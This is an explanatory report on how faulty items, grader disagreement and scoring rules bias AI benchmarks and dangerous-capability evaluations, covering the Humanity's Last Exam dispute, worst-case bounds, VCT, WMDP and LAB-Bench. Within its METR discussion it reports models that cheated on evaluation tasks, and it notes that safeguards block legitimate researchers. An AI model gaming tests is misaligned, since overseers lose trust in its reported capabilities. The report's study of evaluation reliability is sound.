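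Expert adjudicators are most useful when they concentrate on the narrow splits. An adjudicator who is right 95% of the time would correct the verdicts on about 38 of the 256 responses, raising the number of correct verdicts from 942 to about 980. Reviewing the unanimous verdicts would add very little unless the graders share a misconception.

For the bioengineering benchmark *BioEVAL* (2026), researchers used models' results to choose which questions experts should adjudicate. After 21 models answered all 380 multiple-choice items, experts re-examined 40 of the questions. Twenty were those that the fewest models got right, which might have been ambiguous or wrongly keyed. The other 20 were ones that every model got right, which might do little to distinguish between models. The experts came from the group of laboratories that wrote the questions, and some may have known whose question they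 were judging. An adjudicator's opinion is not independent if they have a stake in the item or have already read the original verdicts.

The adjudicator's field of expertise also matters. Eight chemists answered 600 questions for *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning, without seeing the papers the questions came from. Their average accuracy was 73.3%, but one reached 94.1% on questions in his own field. The paper attributes individual wrong answers to the limits of each expert's knowledge. That explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to distrust a simple majority vote, since the dissenters on a specialized question may be the only ones who know the subject.

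Keeping the full distribution of votes avoids deciding which graders are right, but it treats the two failing votes as legitimate even if both graders misread the response. Five votes are also too few for a precise estimate, since a three-to-two result is statistically compatible with about 15% to 95% of all qualified graders passing the response.

The rule for combining graders' verdicts can change a published figure considerably. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with doctoral-level training checked 40 data analyses by AI agents for major methodological errors. Two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the analyses, or 78%, while the average reviewer passed 69%. If all three reviewed every analysis and 78% is the majority's verdict, then all three passed between 12 and 21 of them, so requiring unanimity would have given a pass rate between 30% and 53% from the same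 reviews.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, a counting rule became part of a public dispute about Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, had audited the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its agent Crow and independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation. The 29% figure became widely known, as in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

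One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson, an element scientists have made only a handful of atoms of. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, that some chemists doubt it is "noble", and that surveys of terrestrial matter do not include it. These objections are partly about chemistry and partly about what the question means, so an auditor could call the item either wrongly keyed or ambiguous.

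The benchmark's organizers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, then did their own review. In a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole benchmark and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate for those three subjects rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule the researchers described as close to FutureHouse's.

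The counting rule therefore accounts for about seven of the 11 points between 18% and 29%. Other differences could account for the rest. The organizers' sample included health questions, and FutureHouse's agent could search far more papers than a reviewer normally reads. FutureHouse counted answers that the literature contradicted, while the organizers counted answers that experts disputed. Experts may be wrong to dispute an answer, or may accept one because they share a belief that a literature search would have overturned.

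Neither figure is quite an error rate, but both are high for a benchmark whose rules required precise questions with unambiguous answers. The problem extends beyond chemistry and biology. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

The way the organizers selected questions probably raised the error rate. The two organizations and the benchmark's contributors (2026) report, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 got through a filter that rejected questions AI models could answer. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes such a filter, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail. If 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and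 all of those got through, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000, or about 16%. Experts then reviewed the questions, but they did not have to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse responded to its findings by publishing a smaller set of questions that both Crow and human experts had validated. This form of unanimity filter makes the answer keys more reliable but drops questions on which competent chemists differ. HLE-Verified instead keeps its uncertain questions in a separate group.

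### When one grader would accept either label

A chemistry question normally has a right answer even if experts dispute it, but a single careful rater judging whether a text is harmful may find two labels reasonable. For example, "You people never learn" could be an ethnic insult or a joke between football fans. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and trace it to missing context and loose definitions of properties such as toxicity.

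Most rating tasks allow only one label, so they don't show whether a rater was sure or thought either label was reasonable. Suppose 30% of raters label a comment toxic and 70% label it not toxic. All of them might be sure. But the votes would be the same if 10% were sure it is toxic, 50% were sure it is not, and 40% thought either label was reasonable and chose at random. In this second case, half the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. A website that removes comments when at least 40% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label should remove this one in the second case and leave it up in the first.

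Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the single labels can recover this information unless the instructions specify what raters should do when more than one label fits. They propose instead that raters select every label they consider reasonable, and they call the selected labels a response set.

The loss of information matters when an evaluator chooses a model grader, because the usual test is how often the grader's labels match people's. Suppose people consider ten comments open to either a toxic or a harmless reading, but label them all "not toxic" when they must choose one label. Grader A detects only the harmless reading, labels all ten "not toxic" and matches people every time. Grader B detects both readings, as people do, but labels all ten "toxic" when forced to choose, so it matches none. The evaluator picks A, but B would have been better for a website that aims to remove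 anything with a reasonable toxic reading, because A will let all ten comments through.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a grader by forced labels could give results up to 31% worse than choosing one by response sets. In the toxicity results from an earlier version of the study, which had eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when compared by forced labels. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones.

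These reversals depend partly on an assumption about how many human raters would have accepted both labels, which is unknown because the existing ratings forced them to choose one. The researchers simulated the human response sets using a range of values based on how often the models accepted both labels. The experiments therefore show how badly forced labels can mislead an evaluator, but not how badly they usually do, since that depends on real raters. Fairly few items are needed to estimate the missing information. When the researchers used only 100 items with both kinds of rating, they chose graders almost as good as those they chose with complete information.

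### One standard or the full range of opinion

The argument for a single operational standard is that a test has to measure the same thing each time. If the rubric defines toxicity in detail and explains how to treat borderline comments, a new team of graders can reproduce last year's scores, and a developer can tell what its model did wrong. People who use the result also have to act on it. A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a 60% verdict doesn't settle which. Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is also to specify the task fully wherever possible, which can be as simple as adding a "maybe" option for cases where both labels are reasonable.

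The main objection is that a detailed rubric can produce agreement without resolving the raters' disagreement. If the rubric defines any insult to a group as toxic, even raters who think the rule is silly will label the joke between fans toxic. Kappa goes up, but the raters' opinions have not changed. People who use language differently from the rubric's author may then have their ordinary conversation labeled harmful, and readers won't be able to tell from the published score.

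Preserving the disagreement also lets different users apply different standards to the same data. A children's website might remove a comment if at least one rater in five finds it toxic, while a forum for political debate might require at least four. If three of the five raters call a comment toxic, the website would remove it and the forum would keep it. If the evaluator had stored only the majority label, both sites would receive the label "toxic" with no way to recover the vote count.

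The case for a single standard is much stronger for factual items. If two of five graders fail a correct proof, they have made a mistake rather than expressed a minority perspective, and counting their votes in the score would penalize a model for being right. The distribution of grades on these items is useful mainly for deciding which ones an expert should check.

When graders reasonably disagree about whether a comment is harmful, expertise doesn't make one reading the correct one. An evaluator can still publish a single score, but should state the threshold used to produce it and release the individual ratings. Graders have already produced these ratings before the evaluator combines them, so keeping them takes almost no extra work.

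## Which way does each choice bias a finding about dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the usual method. Evaluators give the model proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activity and compare its results with a threshold for danger. Faulty items can push a dangerous model's score below that threshold, which may lead the developer to release it without protections, or push a harmless model's score above it, which may lead the developer to restrict it.

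Ordinary benchmarks can also affect these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the Medium risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework.

### The size and direction of the bias

Suppose a share *e* of the items is faulty. A model passes a share *p* of the sound items and a share *q* of the faulty ones. If the evaluator keeps every item and scores it under the original key, the result is

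score = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*.

Subtracting *p* gives the difference between this score and the model's pass rate on sound items:

score − *p* = *e*(*q* − *p*).

If 20% of the items are faulty, and the model passes 70% of the sound items but only 20% of the faulty ones, the score is 10 points too low.

Over-strict tests, missing information and most wrong keys make *q* smaller than *p*, so forcing understates what the model can do. Weak tests and memorized keys make *q* larger than *p*, so forcing overstates it. *BenchMarker* (2026) found both patterns in multiple-choice benchmarks, where items with several writing flaws were generally harder for models than other items, and items that also appeared online were generally easier.

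Opposite faults can cancel out. If a model passes half the sound items, one of ten over-strict items and nine of ten items with weak tests, its score is still 50%, although 20 items are faulty. Removing faulty items can also have little effect because the model does about equally well on faulty and sound items. Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 tasks out of its *SWE-bench Verified* runs because of problems such as tests that need network access. Leaving out the same tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's result on the public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%, though the leaderboard's maintainers had already fixed many such problems.

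The bias also depends on how capable the model is. If no model can pass the faulty items, *q* is zero and the score is too low by *ep*. With 20% of items faulty, a model that passes 10% of the sound items loses 2 percentage points, and one that passes 90% loses 18. The error is largest for the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous. No model could score above 80% on such a test, so none would reach a danger threshold set at 85%.

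### Two models near a threshold

Suppose a developer treats a score of 60% or higher as a warning. The test has 100 items, of which 20 are faulty. Model A passes 50 of the 80 sound items and 4 of the faulty ones. Model B passes 45 sound items and 16 faulty ones.

| Treatment of the 20 faulty items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing | 54% | 61% |
| Voiding | 62.5% | 56% |
| Crediting everyone | 70% | 65% |
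| Relabeling, if 8 of the model's 20 answers prove correct | 58% | 53% |

Switching from forcing to voiding changes which model sets off the alarm, from Model B to Model A. The formula gives a bias from forcing of −8.5 points for Model A, which fails most of the faulty items, and +4.75 points for Model B, which passes most of them. Always voiding faulty items can therefore be cautious or lenient, depending on the model.

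Crediting everyone can only raise a score, so it never causes an evaluator to miss a danger that another treatment would reveal. But it triggers the alarm for both models, while relabeling triggers it for neither. If the new keys are right, Model A answered 40% of the relabeled items and 62.5% of the sound ones correctly, so voiding the relabeled items made its score 4.5 points too high.

### Why voiding is not neutral

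Such a difference is likely because evaluators don't remove items at random. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), the MMLU items whose answer keys experts had flagged averaged 1.86 on a difficulty scale, while the other items averaged −0.10. Under a simple formula from item response theory, a model of ability 0 would correctly answer about 13% of items at the higher difficulty and 52% at the lower.

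Much of this gap probably comes from the errors, since a wrong answer key makes an easy question look hard. But some flagged items would be hard even with the right key, because question writers make more mistakes on difficult material and reviewers have more trouble confirming the answers. Recent findings are harder to check because few papers discuss them. Tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down, is even harder to check because two competent laboratories may do the same task differently. A test for dangerous capabilities needs items like these, since a model that only repeats textbooks gives an attacker little more than a library would.

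Removing hard items can lead to a finding of dangerous capability by making the remaining test easier, which raises the model's score. Suppose a test without faults would have 60 routine items, of which a model passes 80%, and 40 hard ones, of which it passes 20%. The model would score 56%. If the evaluator has to void 5 routine items and 15 hard ones as faulty, and the pass rates stay the same, the model passes 44 of the remaining 55 routine items and 5 of the remaining 25 hard ones, for a score of 61%.

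The evaluator can correct for this by scoring the two groups separately and giving them their original weights. Sixty percent of 80% plus 40% of 20% is again 56%. This works if the removed hard items resemble the hard items that remain, but not if they covered something that no other item does. For example, if reviewers void every item about one difficult step in making a weapon, the score no longer indicates whether the model can handle that step.

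An evaluator who discards every item that no model can solve would lose even more. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images. All 12 models failed the same 695 questions, and manual checks found faults in 27.8% of these. Discarding all 695 would therefore remove about 190 faulty questions and about 500 apparently sound ones, which could reveal a new capability.

The way evaluators find faults can also bias the results. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) used an image-recognition model to pick out suspicious labels for experts to check. It left the confirmed label errors in place and reported only an estimate of how common they were, because correcting them would have favored models similar to the one used to find them. Auditing one model's failures favors that model in much the same way.

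Repair avoids some of these problems. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses BenchMarker's finding that removing items with writing errors changed model rankings more than removing items at random. It notes that this does not show what correcting the errors would do, because the removed items may differ in content and difficulty. Stronger evidence would come from repairing each item, keeping the original range of topics and testing every model again.

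### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator who cannot repair the items can still calculate how much they might matter. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes a method for missing data that makes no assumption about what the missing results would have been. Applied to a test with faulty items, it gives

(1 − *e*)*p* ≤ true score ≤ (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*.

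Here the true score is what the model would get if every item were sound. The lower bound assumes it would fail all the items that are now faulty, and the upper bound assumes it would pass them all. Model A's true score is between 50% and 70%, and Model B's is between 45% and 65%. Both ranges include the 60% threshold, so the test cannot show whether either model reaches it.

The distance between the bounds equals the share of faulty items, so a longer test of the same quality does not reduce it. If a fifth of the items are faulty, lengthening the test from 100 items to 1,000 cuts the standard error of a 60% score from about five points to one and a half, but the bounds remain 20 points apart. Voiding the faulty items gives a single score only by assuming that the missing results would resemble the rest, which Manski argues is rarely credible except in an ideal randomized experiment.

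The bounds settle some cases. On the 100-item test, a model that passes fewer than 40 of the 80 sound items is below the threshold regardless of the other 20, and one that passes at least 60 has reached it. Only results from 40 to 59 are undecided.

Additional assumptions can narrow the range but make the finding somewhat less credible. If the evaluator assumes that sound versions of the faulty items would be at least as hard for Model A as the other items, the upper bound on its score falls from 70% to 62.5%, which still leaves the finding undecided. Checking individual answers may be more useful. Model A needs ten of the 20 items to reach 60%, so if experts establish that 11 of its answers are wrong on any reasonable reading, its score cannot exceed 59%, whether or not they agree about the other nine.

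Similar bounds apply when the items are sound but the grader makes mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows how to calculate them from limits on a model grader's error rates, measured against answers whose correctness is already known. Suppose a grader passes 54% of all responses, and checks show that it passes between 85% and 95% of correct responses and at most 5% of wrong ones. The true share of correct responses is then between 54% and 64%, so it is again unclear whether the model reaches a 60% threshold.

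Evaluators of AI models have begun to report such limits. *DiagFlowBench* (2026) tests how models respond when a user departs from a diagnostic procedure, and a model grader sorts the replies into categories. The paper uses the grader's disagreements with people to calculate a worst-case correction for each of six models. The corrections range from 0.5 to 8.7 percentage points and leave the models in the same order. The largest would move one model from 67.4% to 58.7% in one category. Grader errors of that size could reverse a finding based on a fixed threshold, even if they don't change the ranking.

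### Ruling a capability out or in

Faulty items can't overturn a conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the upper bound on its score is below the threshold. To conclude that the model has the capability, the lower bound must reach the threshold. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should therefore score the faulty items in the way that gives the model the highest score and check whether the conclusion still holds.

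In November 2025, METR reported three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The main estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. Dropping seven tasks that METR had identified as problematic raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Dropping those tasks and also counting as successes the runs in which the model had cheated raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. The choice of scoring did not change METR's conclusion, because METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing.

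The method can also be inconclusive. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted the disputed runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate of 71 hours had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR treated none of these figures as a reliable measurement and instead concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

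Even a sound proxy task can give stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one, because it usually covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. If a model cannot do that part, it probably cannot help with the whole attack, but success leaves the rest uncertain. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, conclude that poor results on biology benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are highly ambiguous. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* makes the same point about several levels of testing, from factual questions to laboratory work.

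Ruling out a dangerous capability relies on the model's failures, so evaluators should audit those for false fails, the most serious error in this case. METR called its own practice of checking only failed runs "highly biased", but that bias raises the score, which is the cautious direction when ruling a capability out. If the score stays below the threshold after every doubtful failure is changed to a pass, finding false passes could only lower it further. To rule a capability in, evaluators have to audit the passes, because weak tests or memorized answers may have produced them.

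A finding may also depend on the judgment of very few graders. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's conclusion that a model could not replace the specialists needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. The review agrees with the conclusion but notes that it rests largely on models failing tests that people graded, possibly fewer than ten experts in all. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If graders like these share a mistaken idea of a correct answer, they will wrongly fail some answers, and those errors all favor ruling out the capability.

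How much evidence is enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *M* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model without restrictions and *F* the cost of restricting a safe one. Restricting has the lower expected cost when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model once the probability that it is dangerous passes 10%. A developer who waits until that probability passes 50% is in effect treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

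### Comparing models with human experts

Many danger thresholds refer to the performance of human experts, whose scores are also distorted by faulty items. If the faulty items affect the model and the experts equally, the comparison may still be useful. If 20% of items are faulty and nobody passes any of them, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 8.

Faulty items often affect the experts' scores and the model's score unequally. Suppose a fifth of a test's items are faulty, and experts pass 60% of the sound items while a model passes 55%. The faulty items have wrong keys that the model has memorized, so it passes 70% of them, while the experts pass only 20%. Over the whole test, the model scores 58% and the experts score 52%, so the model appears to have overtaken the experts even though they are better. If the faulty items instead depend on a convention familiar to the experts, the pass rates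 on those items might be reversed. The experts would then score 62% and the model 48%, and a real gap of five points would look like 14.

Correcting the test for only one side also biases the comparison. If the evaluator voids the faulty items for the model but keeps the experts' old score, the model in the first example scores 55% against the experts' 52% and again seems to be ahead. To void the items for both sides, evaluators need to have kept the experts' answers. If they repair the items instead, they need to recruit experts again, which costs far more than rerunning a model.

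Giving people and a model unequal resources can distort the comparison between them, even when every test item is sound. In one biology task in Anthropic's evaluation, people had two to three hours and the model could use up to one million tokens (pieces of text). The Mythos 5.1 review estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

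A low expert score also needs checking, because the questions may be extremely hard or some of the keys may be wrong. Ho and Berg report that experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties on one virology test. Beating the experts shows unusual knowledge if the questions are hard but sound, but a model may also do it by reproducing errors in the keys.

### A ceiling that looks like a plateau

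Developers also use benchmarks to predict when a model might become dangerous. If no model can pass the faulty items, the measured score is (1 − *e*)*p*, where *e* is the share of faulty items and *p* is the score on the sound ones. With 20% of items faulty, a rise from 75% to 95% on the sound items raises the measured score only from 60% to 76%. An evaluator who sees the score level off near 80% may conclude that progress has stalled, when the model is solving almost all the sound items.

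OpenAI faced this question with SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no model could pass any of the tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to the best score. But models had passed some faulty tasks, as they had on SWE-Bench Pro, so the real maximum was higher, and progress may have slowed partly because the remaining sound tasks were hard.

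An error rate close to the share of faulty items is one warning sign. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that on four older benchmarks, including the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K, faulty items outnumbered the errors reported for leading models. The models must therefore have matched the answer key on some of the faulty items, and further gains on those benchmarks could come from learning the keys' mistakes.

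In its November 2025 evaluation, METR estimated the upper limit of what its tests could measure by combining the best result that any model had achieved on each task. The combined result had a time horizon of about 10 hours on the full set and 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. METR notes that this method exaggerates what one model could do, because it uses the luckiest model's result on each task and may include runs with cheating. A model that scores near the combined result may be capable of much more than the tests can measure.

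### Resolving doubt in favor of danger

When results are undecided, an evaluator who can't rule out a dangerous capability can take the precaution of acting as if the model has it. In the 100-item example, the developer would use the upper bound and treat both models as having reached the threshold. Anthropic followed this policy in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. It had not shown that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule this out. Ho and Berg think the decision was largely justified, although they did not find strong evidence that existing models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

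Some developers add a buffer by setting the alarm below the level they consider dangerous. The Google DeepMind paper describes buffers of several months, or of a certain amount of training compute. A buffer can make up for some of the error from faulty items. If the dangerous level is 80% and the alarm is at 60%, a bias of −8.5 points, like Model A's under forcing, uses up less than half of the buffer. But if the developer set the buffer to allow for rapid progress between tests, the bias leaves them less time to respond than planned.

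The precautionary policy, under which doubt leads to restrictions, also gives developers a reason to repair faulty items or obtain better evidence. Ho and Berg point out that developers may underreport dangerous capabilities, or test for them too little, to avoid extra safety work. If doubt counted in favor of release instead, these developers could benefit from leaving a confusing test as it is.

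The way thresholds are defined is another reason to lean toward caution. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that thresholds based on complete weapons development make "not crossed" too easy to conclude. Showing that a model has crossed one takes evidence about nearly the whole process, which nobody can ethically test, while one missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it has not.

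The main objection to crediting faulty items is that alarms become uninformative if those items can set them off. On a 100-item test with a 60% threshold, a model credited with 20 faulty items sets off the alarm by passing half of the sound ones. With 40 faulty items, it needs to pass only a third, and with 60, it sets off the alarm even if it fails every sound item. The result then depends more on the test than on the model, and officials who have seen several such alarms may ignore a real one.

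Restrictions also hinder people doing legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that safeguards in the general version block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards will also block some vaccine researchers and engineers trying to secure their own systems. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that burdensome measures need evidence strong enough to persuade people who doubt the danger, and that developers and governments should agree in advance on what evidence would count.

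Developers may also respond to frequent alarms by changing the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have maxed out and no longer register improvements. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The company judges that its models do not meet the new description, though they may meet the old one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but readers can no longer compare the latest finding directly with earlier ones.

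Which side is right depends partly on how a decision maker weighs the worst case. Manski describes two rules for choices in which nobody can credibly assign probabilities. Maximin chooses the action with the best worst outcome. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best available action is smallest. Suppose restricting a model is worth 0, and releasing it is worth 10 if it is safe and −90 if it is dangerous. Both rules favor restriction. If the benefit of releasing a safe model rises to 100, maximin still favors restriction because it ignores the benefit lost to a false alarm. Minimax regret now favors release, since wrongly restricting the model would lose 100 and wrongly releasing it would lose 90.

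A developer also has intermediate options between full release and full restriction. The essay on intermediate warning levels proposes triggers based on measurements, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how much human correction the model needs. The developer would set the triggers and responses before seeing the results.

Worst-case bounds fit this approach well. An upper bound above the threshold could trigger light measures, such as repairing the faulty items, running further tests and monitoring use more closely. The developer could reserve burdensome restrictions for cases where the lower bound reaches the threshold or there is other strong evidence of danger. Model A, with a range of 50% to 70%, would trigger only the light measures at first. This is reasonable if the developer can repair 20 items before release. If it can't, it still has to decide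 whether to release a model that may be dangerous. Where a missed danger would be catastrophic, there is a strong case for restricting the model until the repairs are done.

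## What do dangerous-capability evaluations do in practice?

The scoring rules of a dangerous-capability test often determine how it treats a faulty item before anyone notices the fault. For example, several biology tests give no partial credit, so a model can lose all credit for a question because of one ambiguous phrase.

### Writing the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model must say what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, published the test with the Center for AI Safety. The test covers standard methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, and leaves out material its makers judged too hazardous. Ho and Berg consider it much more informative about real risks than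 the other two biology tests that developers used most in 2025, WMDP and LAB-Bench, because it tests practical knowledge that textbooks rarely cover.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio also dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The finished test had 322 questions, 221 of them with images.

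Like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, this step tends to keep questions with wrong keys, because a non-expert who finds the right answer online is marked wrong. VCT's reviewers had far fewer questions to examine and probably caught more of the errors, but each key is still the consensus of only a few virologists. SecureBio noticed that AI models consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions. It took this as a reason to rethink how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard, and did not report changing any keys.

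### One ambiguous statement

In the test's multiple-response format, a model reads four to ten statements and selects every one that is correct. It passes only if its selection matches the key exactly. The company Reflection gives the rule as a formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes its model Beam:

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*Ŝᵢ* = *Sᵢ*].

Here *N* is the number of questions, *Sᵢ* is the set of correct statements for question *i*, and *Ŝᵢ* is the set the model selected. The term in the sum is 1 when the two sets match and 0 otherwise.

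This rule makes guessing almost useless. A model that guesses at random on each statement passes a four-statement question one time in 16 and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. But the rule also means that one faulty or ambiguous statement can sharply lower the pass rate for the whole question. Suppose a model judges each of six statements correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It passes the question 53% of the time. If one statement is ambiguous, and the model's answer to it matches the key only half the time, the pass rate falls to 30%. If the key is wrong about that statement, the pass rate falls to 6%. If each statement were scored separately, the model's average would fall only from 90% to 83% in the first case and 77% in the second.

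Questions with more statements are more likely to include an ambiguous one. If 2% of statements are ambiguous, about 8% of four-statement questions and 18% of ten-statement questions contain at least one.

These faults mostly cause false fails, so forcing biases the result toward ruling a capability out. They are easy to correct once someone finds them. A saved response records the model's verdict on every statement, so the evaluator can drop the ambiguous statement and check the other verdicts against the answer key without running the model again. The shortened question is slightly easier because the model has one fewer chance to make a mistake.

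All-or-nothing scoring can also turn a model's moderate lead over people on single statements into a two-to-one lead on whole questions. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on VCT, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. On a question with seven statements, those scores correspond to judging about 89% and 81% of the statements correctly, if the mistakes are independent.

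SecureBio attributes the experts' low scores to individual virologists being worse than expected at identifying the consensus of their field, which models have absorbed from their training text. Ambiguous statements could also produce low scores. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that experts should be able to pass a task themselves, but these specialists averaged 22%. Their answers on individual statements would help explain why. If most of the specialists who failed a question misjudged the same statement, that statement deserves another review, but if their mistakes were scattered, the question is probably just hard.

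### Current scores

Models have since moved further ahead of the experts. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

A second version, VCT-V2, came out on July 24, 2026, with 279 questions. Image questions fell from 221 to 172, while text-only questions rose from 101 to 107. Reflection describes the new version but doesn't explain why the questions changed or say whether any had faulty keys.

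Reflection ran 13 open models on the 107 text-only questions. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Beam tied for third with 52%, while experts scored 21.1%. These results are not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's because they leave out the images and come from a different version of the test. With 107 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is almost five points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

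Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain the models' lead over people. GPT-5.5 scored about 30 points above the experts' average, so roughly 30% or more of the questions would need faults that let the model pass and made the experts fail. A few bad statements could change the exact scores, but it is still fairly secure to conclude that models outperform individual specialists on this test.

### Corrections to WMDP and LAB-Bench

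WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for attacks, has fewer questions than when its makers announced it. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave the number as 4,157, while the 2024 conference paper of the same name gives 3,668.

The project's update notices, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, explain some of the changes. In March 2024, the makers fixed a problem with the random ordering of answer options in the cyber questions. In April, they corrected formatting and character encoding. They also removed some cyber questions that were too long to run conveniently and, after comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, some biology questions with too little potential for misuse.

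None of these reasons involves a wrong answer key. Removing harmless biology questions probably made the test a better measure of danger. But a question's length doesn't determine whether it is sound, and the long questions may have been among the hardest. The April notice does not include the number of questions removed or the effect on any model's score. Because of the removals, two WMDP scores from early 2024 may cover different questions.

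Researchers still use the benchmark without a firm estimate of its error rate. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested a model on WMDP and LAB-Bench. It warns that the labels in biology tests can be poor and says it did not check them.

LAB-Bench tests research skills such as reading figures and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Its maker, FutureHouse, does not appear to have published a list of corrections. FutureHouse wrote the protocol questions by inserting artificial errors into public protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real mistakes, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. If they are right, the questions can measure the wrong thing even when their answer keys are correct.

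FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench* also warns that its human baseline for one part, Cloning Scenarios, may be unreasonably low because the questions were so laborious that participants often did not think them worth the time. A developer who used that baseline as a danger threshold could judge a model dangerous too early. The UK AI Security Institute's version of *LAB-Bench*, which other evaluators can run, has only 33 Cloning Scenarios questions, so each is worth about three percentage points.

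The company Edison Scientific has since released LABBench2, which has more than 1,900 tasks and no multiple-choice questions. This gets rid of wrong options that give away the answer, but open-ended answers are harder to grade.

An audit of another biology test, BixBench, found faults that simply checking the answer keys would miss. BixBench asks agents to analyze biological data, and the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes how auditors used an AI system to rerun its analyses. Some questions did not specify which samples to leave out, or whether to count only members of both groups or members of either one. In other cases, the official analysis reproduced the answer in the key but did not answer the question as written. The auditors therefore sorted the questions into those suitable for strict scoring, those that needed several accepted answers or a range, and those that needed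 further investigation.

### Broken environments and unfinished runs

Agent tasks in software and cybersecurity can also fail because the environment is broken. One way to check is to run a known solution. Reflection did this with the command-line tasks it used to train Beam. A script containing the reference solution had to pass all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to fail all five. Reflection also had an agent try to pass each task with incomplete or incorrect work, and removed every task where the agent succeeded.

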